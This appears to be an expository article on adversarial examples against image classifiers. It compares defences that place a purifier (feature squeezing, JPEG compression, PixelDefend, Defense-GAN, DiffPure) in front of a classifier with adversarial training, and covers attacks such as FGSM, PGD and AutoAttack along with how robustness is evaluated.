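# Model-agnostic and attack-agnostic defences against adversarial examples, and whether they can be combined with robust classifiers

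## Adversarial examples and defences that leave the classifier unchanged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied case is image classification, where adding a faint pattern to a photograph changes the classifier's label from right to wrong. Some researchers build or train the classifier so that small changes to the input don't change its answer. Others leave the classifier alone and put a *purifier* in front of it, which tries to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. Since a purifier doesn't change the classifier, it seems that the two defences could be combined. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether that works.

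### Budgets and accuracies

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example in the usual way, as an image x′ that is close to an original image x but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum distance allowed between the two. An attack may search every valid image within distance ε of x, and it succeeds if it finds one that the classifier mislabels.

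Two ways of measuring distance dominate. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker move every colour value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so it limits the total and leaves the attacker free to distribute it. Take CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, 3,072 numbers in all. The usual L2 budget there is 0.5, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could spend all of it on one number, shifting it by about 127 levels, or spread it evenly and shift every number by a little over 2. (Papers write the common L-infinity budget as 8/255, as 0.031 or simply as 8, depending on the scale they use. It is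 the same budget.)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes can fool neural networks because the networks behave much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by εmn. The total therefore grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions cancel on average.

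Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a system labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and many of the field's problems come from overlooking this.

### How attacks use gradients

Someone who has the classifier's weights θ can compute how a small change in each colour value of an image would affect the loss L, the measure of error that training minimises. These effects make up the gradient of L with respect to the image. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image so that L increases, much as training uses the gradient with respect to θ to reduce L.

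The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper. For an image x with true label y,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one of the tested networks misclassify 89.4% of the images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that this single-step method was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

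Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted one if a step leaves the budget. Some papers call this procedure, or a close variant, the basic iterative method (BIM). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how dependable PGD is by running it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points inside the budget. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar values of the loss. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

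That was somewhat optimistic. At a budget of 8 levels, their own CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on some of the images where the tested attack failed.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to make that bound tighter and the measurement less dependent on who performs it. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

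- PGD with an automatic step size, which starts large and halves when progress stalls.
- The same procedure with a different loss. The standard loss can have a gradient of practically zero when a classifier is extremely confident, and the attack then has nothing to follow. The replacement loss does not change when someone multiplies all the classifier's scores by a constant.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
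- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, guided by the classifier's output scores.

AutoAttack runs four different attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. The variety matters because one published CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the gap was only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

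AutoAttack is still the standard attack for measuring robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models give up, takes its robustness figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the benchmark's standard tool. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It also has to be modified for some defences. For classifiers with random components, they averaged the gradient over 20 computations at each step and left out FAB. Papers that evaluate a purifier with AutoAttack therefore need to state how the attack handled the purifier.

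### Training the classifier to resist

Adversarial training is the standard defence that changes the classifier itself. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, weighting the losses on clean and attacked images equally. Their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

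One-step examples turn out to be poor teachers at larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on them fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. They stated the goal as a min-max problem instead:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner problem, the attacker picks the perturbation δ that most increases the current classifier's loss, and in the outer problem, the defender picks the weights that minimise this worst-case loss on average over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice PGD approximates it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch of images went through seven PGD steps, and the weights were then updated on the perturbed images.

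Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from one 2018 conference, and this method was one of only two whose claimed robustness they could not reduce. However, it requires roughly eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, because it runs seven attack steps before every weight update. It also gave the network a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The robustness applies largely to the kind of perturbation used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited protection under other distance measures.

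### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker can see. With a purifier in front of the classifier, three settings need separate names.

A *black-box* attacker has no access to the weights, but can query the system and learn from its answers, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result transfers. Transfer often works, since models with different architectures tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples, but it is weaker than direct access. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference with seven-step PGD. Their network kept 50.0% accuracy when the attack used its own gradients, 64.2% when the attack used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it used a copy that had received only ordinary training. The last figure is barely below clean accuracy and is very weak evidence of the network's robustness.

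In a *classifier-only* attack, which many papers call grey-box, the attacker has the classifier's weights and computes the perturbation against the classifier alone. In an *end-to-end* attack, also called an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both the classifier and the purifier and targets the output of the whole system. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows how it makes them but cannot predict the outcomes.

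Accuracy can be much lower when the attacker knows about the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters that need little computation on web-shop pages of the kind that AI agents take as input. With JPEG compression as the purifier, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the corresponding figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The samples were small, but the uncertainty intervals do not overlap in either case.

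The older labels do not reliably show which setting a paper used. "White-box" should mean that the attacker sees everything, as Athalye and colleagues use it. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) also say that they consider only white-box attacks in *PixelDefend*, an early and influential purifier paper, but they mean that the attacker has access to the classifier's weights. The attacks in their main results ignore the purifier, so they are classifier-only.

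### Putting the defence in front

A purification defence passes the input x through a purifier g before the classifier f, so the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). Athalye and colleagues describe a large family of defences in this form, with the requirement that g(x) ≈ x, because a purifier that changed its input too much would spoil clean images too. Otherwise, g can be almost anything. Feature squeezing, one of the simplest, reduces the number of colour levels and then smooths the image with a median filter. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make small changes that bring the image closer to the training data.

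Song and colleagues describe their method as agnostic to both the classifier and the attack, and conclude that it can protect models already in use and work alongside defences built into a particular classifier. A company that rents a model from a third party cannot retrain it, but can filter the images it sends to the model. One purifier might serve several classifiers that take the same kind of image. If the purifier or the classifier goes out of date, its owner can replace it and keep the other. *NADD* (2026), a paper on a recent type of purifier, adds that robust classifiers still generalise poorly to new kinds of attack without retraining, and presents purification as a complement to them.

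In *Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (2024), Wu and colleagues argue for fast defences by considering a provider whose model is already in service when an attack begins. Adversarial training would take a great deal of computation and time, and losses would continue until the new model was ready. Adversarial training may not even be feasible, because the provider may have pruned the model before deployment, removing weights to reduce the computation it needs, and pruned models can be hard to fine-tune. A component that the provider could quickly put in front of the existing model, without altering it, would be useful even if it were less thorough.

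These arguments are mostly about convenience and don't depend on whether the purifier works. Song and colleagues' last point, about combining defences, is about security. They reported that PixelDefend and adversarial training together did better than either alone, and suggested that this was because an adversarially trained classifier tolerates the perturbation that purification leaves behind. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the combination end to end and found it no more robust than the adversarially trained classifier alone.

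Placing a purifier g in front of a classifier f can make the system more or less robust than f alone. The classifier alone is robust at an image x if f is right on every altered version of x that the attack budget allows. The combined system is robust at x if f is right on everything that g produces from those versions. A purifier that pulls altered images back towards x makes them easier to classify, but an attacker who knows g can look for inputs that it moves the wrong way. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend may change each colour value by up to 16 levels. After an attack of 8 levels, the classifier could therefore receive an image 24 levels away from the original, three times the distance that its adversarial training covered, even if g(x) is close to x.

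A defence g improves an already robust classifier f if f(g(x)) has higher robust accuracy than f(x) on the same images and at the same budget, when the attacker knows both f and g and attacks them together. Showing that f(g(x)) beats an ordinary, undefended classifier does not establish this, and neither does testing against an attack on the classifier alone.

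## How a purifier cleans an input

A purifier has to turn an altered image into something close to the original, without access to the original or to any record of which pixels the attacker changed or by how much. Every purifier therefore relies on a general rule about which details are unlikely to matter for an image's label, and it removes or replaces those details in every image, attacked or not. Purifiers generally have a setting that controls how much they remove. Removing more eliminates more of the perturbation but can also remove information that the classifier needs.

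### Fixed transformations

The simplest purifiers apply the same arithmetic to every image and need no training. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, studied two of them: reducing the number of colour levels, and smoothing. To reduce a colour value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, to i bits, they compute

round( v · (2ⁱ − 1) ) / (2ⁱ − 1).

With i = 4, only 16 of the usual 256 levels remain, spaced 17 apart (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255). A colour value of 120 is rounded to 119. If an attacker raises it to 127, it is still rounded to 119, which removes the perturbation. If the attacker raises it to 128, it is rounded to 136, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 17. Rounding erases changes that stay on one side of a rounding boundary and enlarges many of those that cross it.

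In an extreme example from Xu and colleagues, an attacker makes an image whose values are all either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but rounding each value to a single bit turns it into a black-and-white picture of the attacker's choice. For this reason, they used squeezing to detect attacks instead of proposing a single squeezer as a defence. They compared the classifier's output on the original image with its output on the squeezed one and rejected the image if the two differed too much.

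Xu and colleagues' main smoothing method was a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If a 2 × 2 window contains the values 118, 119, 121 and 250, the two middle values are 119 and 121. Their implementation takes the larger, so the 250 disappears. This suits attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, which rounding can't undo. They tried two such attacks on CIFAR-10, each altering about 2% of the pixels. The classifier labelled 7% and 10% of the attacked images correctly with 4-bit colour, compared with 88% and 85% with the median filter.

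Their CIFAR-10 results also show the drawbacks of each squeezer. The right-hand column is an average over eleven attacks, each run on 100 images and computed against the classifier without the squeezer.

| Squeezer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| 5-bit colour | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| 4-bit colour | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 89.29% | 77.27% |

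The squeezers that restored more attacked images also spoiled more clean ones, though the amount of damage depends on the images. On MNIST, reducing the images to pure black and white lowered clean accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, because handwritten digits are nearly black and white already. Chaining squeezers can lower clean accuracy further. When Song and colleagues used both kinds in their comparison with PixelDefend, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 84%.

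JPEG compression rounds the strengths of patterns in an image instead of its colours. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and expresses each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, whose loss people barely notice, so many of those weights become zero. A lower quality setting makes all the steps larger.

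Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, expected JPEG compression to help because most photographs in the standard training sets are JPEG files. An attacker's perturbation almost certainly produces an image that JPEG would not have produced, and compressing it again might make it more like the training images. They used FGSM to attack a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then compressed the results at quality 75. On clean images, the classifier gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 lowered the probability of that label to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. With perturbations of 5/255 and 10/255, compression made hardly any difference.

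Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well. They took the change JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled it randomly across the pixels, and added the shuffled version to the attacked image instead. The images stayed adversarial, so JPEG's benefit depends on where it makes its changes, not just on their size. They did not know why JPEG worked. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the gain to suppressing fine, high-frequency patterns.

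Stronger compression removes larger perturbations, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images. *Shield* (2018) proposes retraining the classifier on heavily compressed images so that it tolerates stronger compression. Retraining raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points against attacks with large perturbations, but lost the convenience of leaving the classifier unchanged.

### PixelDefend: moving an image towards the training data

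JPEG compression treats fine detail the same way whether it belongs to a cat's fur or to an attack. PixelDefend instead uses a learned model of what images normally look like, and changes the pixel values to which the model assigns low probability.

Song and colleagues based their purifier on the hypothesis that adversarial examples mostly lie in low-probability regions of the distribution that produced the training images. Few training images come from such regions, so a classifier's predictions there are unreliable. This would also help explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others, since classifiers trained on the same data would be unreliable in the same regions.

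To test the hypothesis, they needed a way to compute the probability of an image. They used a PixelCNN, a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of colour values, ordered row by row, and predicts each value from the ones before it. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values,

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁).

Each factor comes from a distribution over the 256 possible levels. Song and colleagues trained the PixelCNN only on clean images, so it had no information about any attack or about the classifier. It still typically gave attacked images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean ones. (That sounds like more than it is. With 3,072 factors, a thousandfold drop needs an average change of only about 0.003 bits per colour value.)

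They then turned the probability into a p-value, which shows how unusual an image is compared with the training set:

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

N is the number of training images, and T is the number of them whose PixelCNN probability is no higher than that of the new image. For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000, so an image with T = 499 has a p-value of 500/50,001, or about 0.01. Images from the training distribution should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Clean test images came close to this, but attacked images did not. The difference was clearest for FGSM and BIM, and smaller for attacks that minimise the perturbation.

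These results support the hypothesis for the attacks Song and colleagues tried, but they don't show that low probability is what fools the classifier. Random noise of up to 8 levels also pushed images into low-probability regions, and the classifier still labelled 87% of them correctly, compared with 92% of clean images. Song and colleagues attribute this to a bias that many neural networks share. The attacks also weren't designed to keep the images probable, so the experiment can't rule out high-probability adversarial examples. Song and colleagues note that the PixelCNN is much better at detecting changes that lower an image's probability than changes that raise it.

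Purification then becomes an optimisation problem. Given an input X, find the image X* that solves

maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend.

The purifier may change each colour value by at most ε_defend. With ε_defend = 16, each value has up to 33 options, so there are up to 33³⁰⁷² candidate images, too many for any computer to check. Song and colleagues first tried L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that follows gradients while keeping each variable between an upper and a lower limit. They ran it on ten attacked images, from 100 random starting points each, and most runs lowered the probability instead of raising it. They attributed this to the PixelCNN's rugged probability function, whose slope at one point is a poor guide to where more probable images lie.

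Their alternative is greedy. It goes through the colour values in the PixelCNN's own order and does the following for each one:

1. Take the value x from the input and allow the range from x − ε_defend to x + ε_defend, cut off at 0 and 255.
2. Run the PixelCNN on the partly purified image to get a probability for each of the 256 levels.
3. Replace x with the most probable level in the allowed range.

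Suppose the input value is 120 and ε_defend is 16, so the algorithm can choose any of the 33 values from 104 to 136. If the PixelCNN gives 150 the highest probability overall and 115 the highest within that range, the algorithm writes 115 into the image and uses it instead of 120 to predict the next value. The value before the attack might have been 112, which is also in the range, but the algorithm chooses the most probable value whether or not it is the original. The resulting image is more probable than the attacked one and close to it, but it may not resemble the original.

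The algorithm never revises a value it has chosen, even if 115 makes the rest of the image less probable than 118 would have, but it did much better than L-BFGS-B. Purified images were more probable than attacked ones, though still less probable than clean ones, and their p-values were spread more evenly. For two of the attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the p-values of purified and normal images were almost indistinguishable. This check is partly circular, because the same PixelCNN was used to choose the new values and to score the result. It shows that the search works, but not that the purified images have the right content. Athalye and colleagues later found perturbations that remain effective after purification, and the accuracy of PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier fell to 9%.

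The most important setting is ε_defend. If it is smaller than the attacker's budget, the purifier may be unable to restore the original value even if the PixelCNN predicts it perfectly. If it is very large, the purifier starts to change what the image shows. At ε_defend = 255, every value could take any level, so the algorithm would return the same image whatever the input. Song and colleagues therefore chose values above the attack budgets they expected but low enough to keep clean accuracy high. They used 16 on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell from 92% to about 85%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they used 32, and clean accuracy fell from 93% to 88%.

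### Defense-GAN: replacing the image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, also use a model of clean images, but they don't edit the input. They train a generator G, a network that turns a short vector of random numbers z into an image, and look for the vector whose image is closest to the input:

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖².

The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x. There is no formula for z*, so Defense-GAN runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps from several random starting points and uses the best match.

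PixelDefend limits how far each colour value may move. Defense-GAN has no such limit, but every image it produces has to come from its generator. How well it works depends on whether the generator can reproduce clean images but not perturbations. A generator that can produce too narrow a range of images loses real detail, such as an unusual handwriting style, while one that could reproduce any image would reproduce the perturbation too. Samangouei and colleagues argue that a generator trained under ideal conditions would recover clean images almost exactly. Their experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are much easier for a generator to reproduce than colour photographs.

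### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It usually generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, which starts from the attacked image instead. DiffPure adds a limited amount of noise, which is meant to obscure the perturbation, and then uses the model to remove the noise and recover a clean image.

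Time t runs from 0, where the image has no added noise, to 1, where almost nothing else remains. DiffPure goes forward to a chosen time t* in a single calculation:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · η, where α(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds ).

Here xₐ is the attacked image, η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and β(t) sets how quickly noise replaces the image. DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model comes from the code for *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), in which β rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20. For t* = 0.1, the setting that Nie and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks of 8/255, this gives

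∫β = 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095,

α = e^(−0.1095) ≈ 0.896, √α ≈ 0.947, √(1 − α) ≈ 0.322.

The forward step therefore keeps about 95% of the image's contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.322. The model represents colour values from −1 to 1, as *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) notes, so its scale is twice as wide as the usual one from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, and the forward step shrinks it to 0.059. In colour levels, the noise added to each value has a standard deviation of about 41, more than five times the perturbation of just under 8.

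This comparison makes the noise look more effective than it is, because the perturbation, unlike the noise, is a coordinated pattern. If the attacker uses the full budget on all 3,072 values, the shrunken perturbation has an L2 length of 0.059 × √3,072, or about 3.3. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.322 along the direction of that pattern, so someone who knew the pattern could detect it in the noisy image at about ten standard deviations. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same effect for linear models. At t* = 0.1, the noise masks the perturbation at each pixel but does not erase it from the image as a whole, so much depends on how the diffusion model then denoises the image.

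Nie and colleagues' first theorem concerns the forward step. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and qₜ the distribution of attacked images after the same treatment. They prove that

d/dt D_KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) = −½ β(t) · D_F(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ≤ 0.

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily one could tell samples from the two distributions apart. D_F, the Fisher divergence, is the average squared difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. So the clean and attacked distributions keep getting closer as noise is added to both. By t = 1, less than 1% of the original contrast remains and both are almost pure noise.

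However, the theorem establishes only that the two distributions are closer at t* = 0.1 than they were at the start, not how close they are. It also does not account for labels. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and an attacker could swap each cat photograph with a dog photograph from the same set. The clean and attacked distributions would be identical, with zero divergence, but every label would be wrong. An attacker with a small budget can't do this, but the example shows that matching distributions don't guarantee the right answer for any particular image.

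After the forward step, DiffPure solves the following equation backwards in time, from t* to 0:

dx̂ = −½ β(t) · [ x̂ + 2·s(x̂, t) ] dt + √β(t) · dw̄.

The function s is the diffusion model's estimate of the *score*, the gradient of log pₜ. It points in the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable fastest. The last term adds random noise. A computer has to solve the equation in small steps, and for a step of size h, it amounts to

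x̂ ← x̂ + ½βh · x̂ + βh · s(x̂, t) + √(βh) · η.

The first addition restores contrast that the forward step removed, the second moves the image towards more probable images, and the third adds a little new noise. Nie and colleagues used h = 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps.

The reverse process adds noise while removing it, because undoing the forward process correctly requires both this noise and a score term of this strength. The noise also makes the output slightly different each time the same input is purified. Nie and colleagues tried a deterministic version, which halves the score term and drops the noise. Clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy in their tests fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They suggest that a purifier with little randomness is easier to attack.

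### How much noise to add

Their second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean image x. If δ is the attacker's perturbation and distances are L2, then with probability at least 1 − ρ,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · Cₛ, where γ = ½ ∫₀^t* β(s) ds.

The constant C equals √(2d + 4√(d·ln(1/ρ)) + 4·ln(1/ρ)) for an image with d colour values. The term containing C accounts for the noise that DiffPure adds in both directions. The last term accounts for the model's corrections. The theorem assumes that the length of s never exceeds Cₛ/2. Both terms grow with t*, so adding more noise allows more damage to the image.

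The bound is very loose. For CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and a perturbation of 8/255, the first term is at most 3.5 and the second is about 27.5. A distance of 27.5 corresponds to a typical change of 63 levels in every colour value, and the third term adds to it. The bound therefore can't guarantee that any image keeps its label. It is also lowest at t* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing and returns the attacked image. The first theorem is a reason to make t* large and the second a reason to make it small, but neither determines what value to use.

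Nie and colleagues settled this by experiment. The table shows the results of the forward formula for some of the values they used. The rows for ImageNet and CelebA-HQ (a set of photographs of celebrities' faces) involve other diffusion models. *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method that also adds noise and removes it, gives the same range of β for those models.

| t* | Contrast kept | Noise, in colour levels | Images and attack budget |
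|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 97% | 32 | CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 41 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 |
| 0.15 | 89% | 59 | ImageNet, L-infinity of 4/255 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 122 | CelebA-HQ, L-infinity of 16/255 |

The noise in the last row would obscure most of a CIFAR-10 image. Larger photographs can probably tolerate more noise because many neighbouring pixels show the same feature. The CelebA-HQ classifiers also only had to recognise a single attribute, such as whether a person was wearing glasses.

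When Nie and colleagues increased t* on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Up to a point, the extra noise removes more of the perturbation than of the content. Beyond that, the classifier starts to misclassify unattacked images. At t* = 1, DiffPure would generate a practically new image, unrelated to the input. The output would also be unrelated to the input for PixelDefend at ε_defend = 255 and for colour reduction with only one level. In all these cases, an attacker could not influence the output, but the classifier would have no information about the original image.

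Some changes to an image survive purification at any usable t*. Nie and colleagues list colour-related corruptions as a limitation of DiffPure, because diffusion models are sensitive to an image's colours. Larger perturbations also needed more noise, so the best t* varied with the attack. Setting t* therefore requires guessing which attacks the purifier will face.

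## What attack-agnostic means and how far it holds

Song and colleagues call PixelDefend attack-agnostic, and Nie and colleagues describe purification as making no assumptions about the form of attack, even though both had to choose settings that suit some attacks better than others. Whether these descriptions are accurate depends on which of three claims the term stands for:

- The designers used no adversarial examples to build the defence.
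- They tuned none of its settings to an attack they expected.
- The defence works against kinds of attack they hadn't considered.

PixelDefend and DiffPure both meet the condition about adversarial examples, since their generative models learned only from clean images. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) doesn't meet it, because it fine-tunes DiffPure's diffusion model on L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. It still claims to protect against unseen threats, and tests this with attacks under other norms.

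None of the three claims covers an attacker who optimises against the defence. They describe what the designers knew, and an attacker may learn about the defence later. Nobody designed JPEG compression with adversarial examples in mind, so it is about as attack-agnostic as a purifier can be. In an experiment that *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* cites, JPEG compression reduced the success rate of an attack on a model that interprets images and text from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the perturbation through the compression step raised the rate to 53.3%.

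### Settings that depend on the attack

Choosing PixelDefend's limit ε_defend requires at least a rough upper estimate of the attacker's budget. PixelDefend was also sensitive to the attack's size, contrary to what Song and colleagues set out to show by keeping ε_defend at 16 on CIFAR-10 while varying the attack. With an ordinary ResNet classifier, accuracy under the strongest classifier-only attack they tried fell from 71% at a budget of 2 levels to 46% at 8 and 24% at 16. These accuracies were still much higher than the 7%, 0% and 0% without purification.

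To reduce the damage to clean images, Song and colleagues also proposed Adaptive PixelDefend, which purifies an image only if its probability under the PixelCNN is low.

The paper's statement of the rule contradicts this aim. It sets ε_defend to zero if the image's probability is *below* a threshold, which would leave the improbable images alone and purify the probable ones. The appendix suggests an explanation, because it gives the thresholds in bits per dimension:

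bits per dimension = −log₂ p(X) / n,

where n is the number of colour values. A probable image has a low score on this scale, so leaving images alone when they score below the threshold is what Song and colleagues intended. The sentence in the main text most likely names the wrong quantity. (The appendix seems to contain the reverse slip. Song and colleagues write that they chose the lowest threshold that did no harm against the strongest attack. In bits per dimension, the lowest threshold is zero, which exempts no images at all, so "lowest" makes sense only for a probability.)

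On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 3.2 bits and clean test images average 3.0, so an average clean image would not be purified. On Fashion-MNIST, the threshold was 1.8 bits and the average is 2.7, so an average clean image would be purified.

Song and colleagues concede that the adaptive version is not strictly attack-agnostic, because they chose these thresholds using validation data and their knowledge of the possible attacks. This seems hard to avoid, since a small perturbation probably raises an image's score less than a large one, and a threshold that catches attacks of 8 levels may miss attacks of 2 levels. The benefit was also small. In front of an adversarially trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, the adaptive version raised clean accuracy from 88% to 90%, and accuracy under the strongest attack of 8 levels from 69% to 70%.

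DiffPure's noise setting t* raises the same problem. Nie and colleagues describe their method as agnostic to the threat, but on CIFAR-10 they used more noise against L-infinity attacks than against L2 attacks. They also tested StAdv, an attack that shifts the positions of pixels instead of adding to their colours, and found that it needed the most noise, with a best t* of 0.15. (Their text gives 0.075 as the best value for L-infinity and 0.1 for L2. These are probably the wrong way round, since the main experiments use the opposite values and the next sentence describes the L2 attack as the one that disturbs images least.)

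Later tests with stronger attacks make the exact value of t* look less important. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared t* = 0.1 with t* = 0.125. Robust accuracy was 44.5% at 0.1 and 40.6% at 0.125 under L-infinity attacks, 72.7% and 75.6% under L2 attacks, and 12.9% at both values under StAdv. With only 512 test images, differences of three or four points could be chance. Li and colleagues found no best value, because robust accuracy kept rising and clean accuracy kept falling as they added noise. In that case, t* mostly determines how much clean accuracy the defender gives up.

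Chen and colleagues nevertheless list the need to adjust t* as a limitation of DiffPure and present their own methods as agnostic to specific threats. One of these methods is likelihood maximisation, a purifier that uses a diffusion model to move an image towards higher probability. It limits how much each colour value can change, much like ε_defend. They set this limit to 8/255 after trying several values on 100 test images, against an attack with the same budget.

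### Attacks under other norms

Adversarial training is the natural comparison for the claim about new kinds of attack, because it protects best against the perturbations used in training. In 2022, Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier and three attacks: AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 1, and StAdv with a distortion limit of 0.05. They used t* = 0.125 for all three. The figures for the other defences come from earlier papers.

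| Defence | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| Adv. CRAIG | 83.2% | 40.0% | 33.9% | 49.6% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

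Perceptual adversarial training and Adv. CRAIG are meant to make adversarial training work against unseen attacks. DiffPure beat the better of the two by 30 points under L-infinity, 36 under L2 and 5.4 under StAdv. Under L2, the classifier trained on L2 attacks is a stronger baseline than either, and DiffPure beat it by 23 points.

These figures depend on how well the attacks handled DiffPure's long chain of random steps. Chen and colleagues repeated the test at the same t* with exact gradients and a larger classifier. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 40.6% under L-infinity and from 55.0% to 12.9% under StAdv. Four classifiers with L-infinity or L2 adversarial training did worse under StAdv, at 3% to 5%, but perceptual adversarial training reached 39.7%. DiffPure therefore lost most of its advantage on distorted images.

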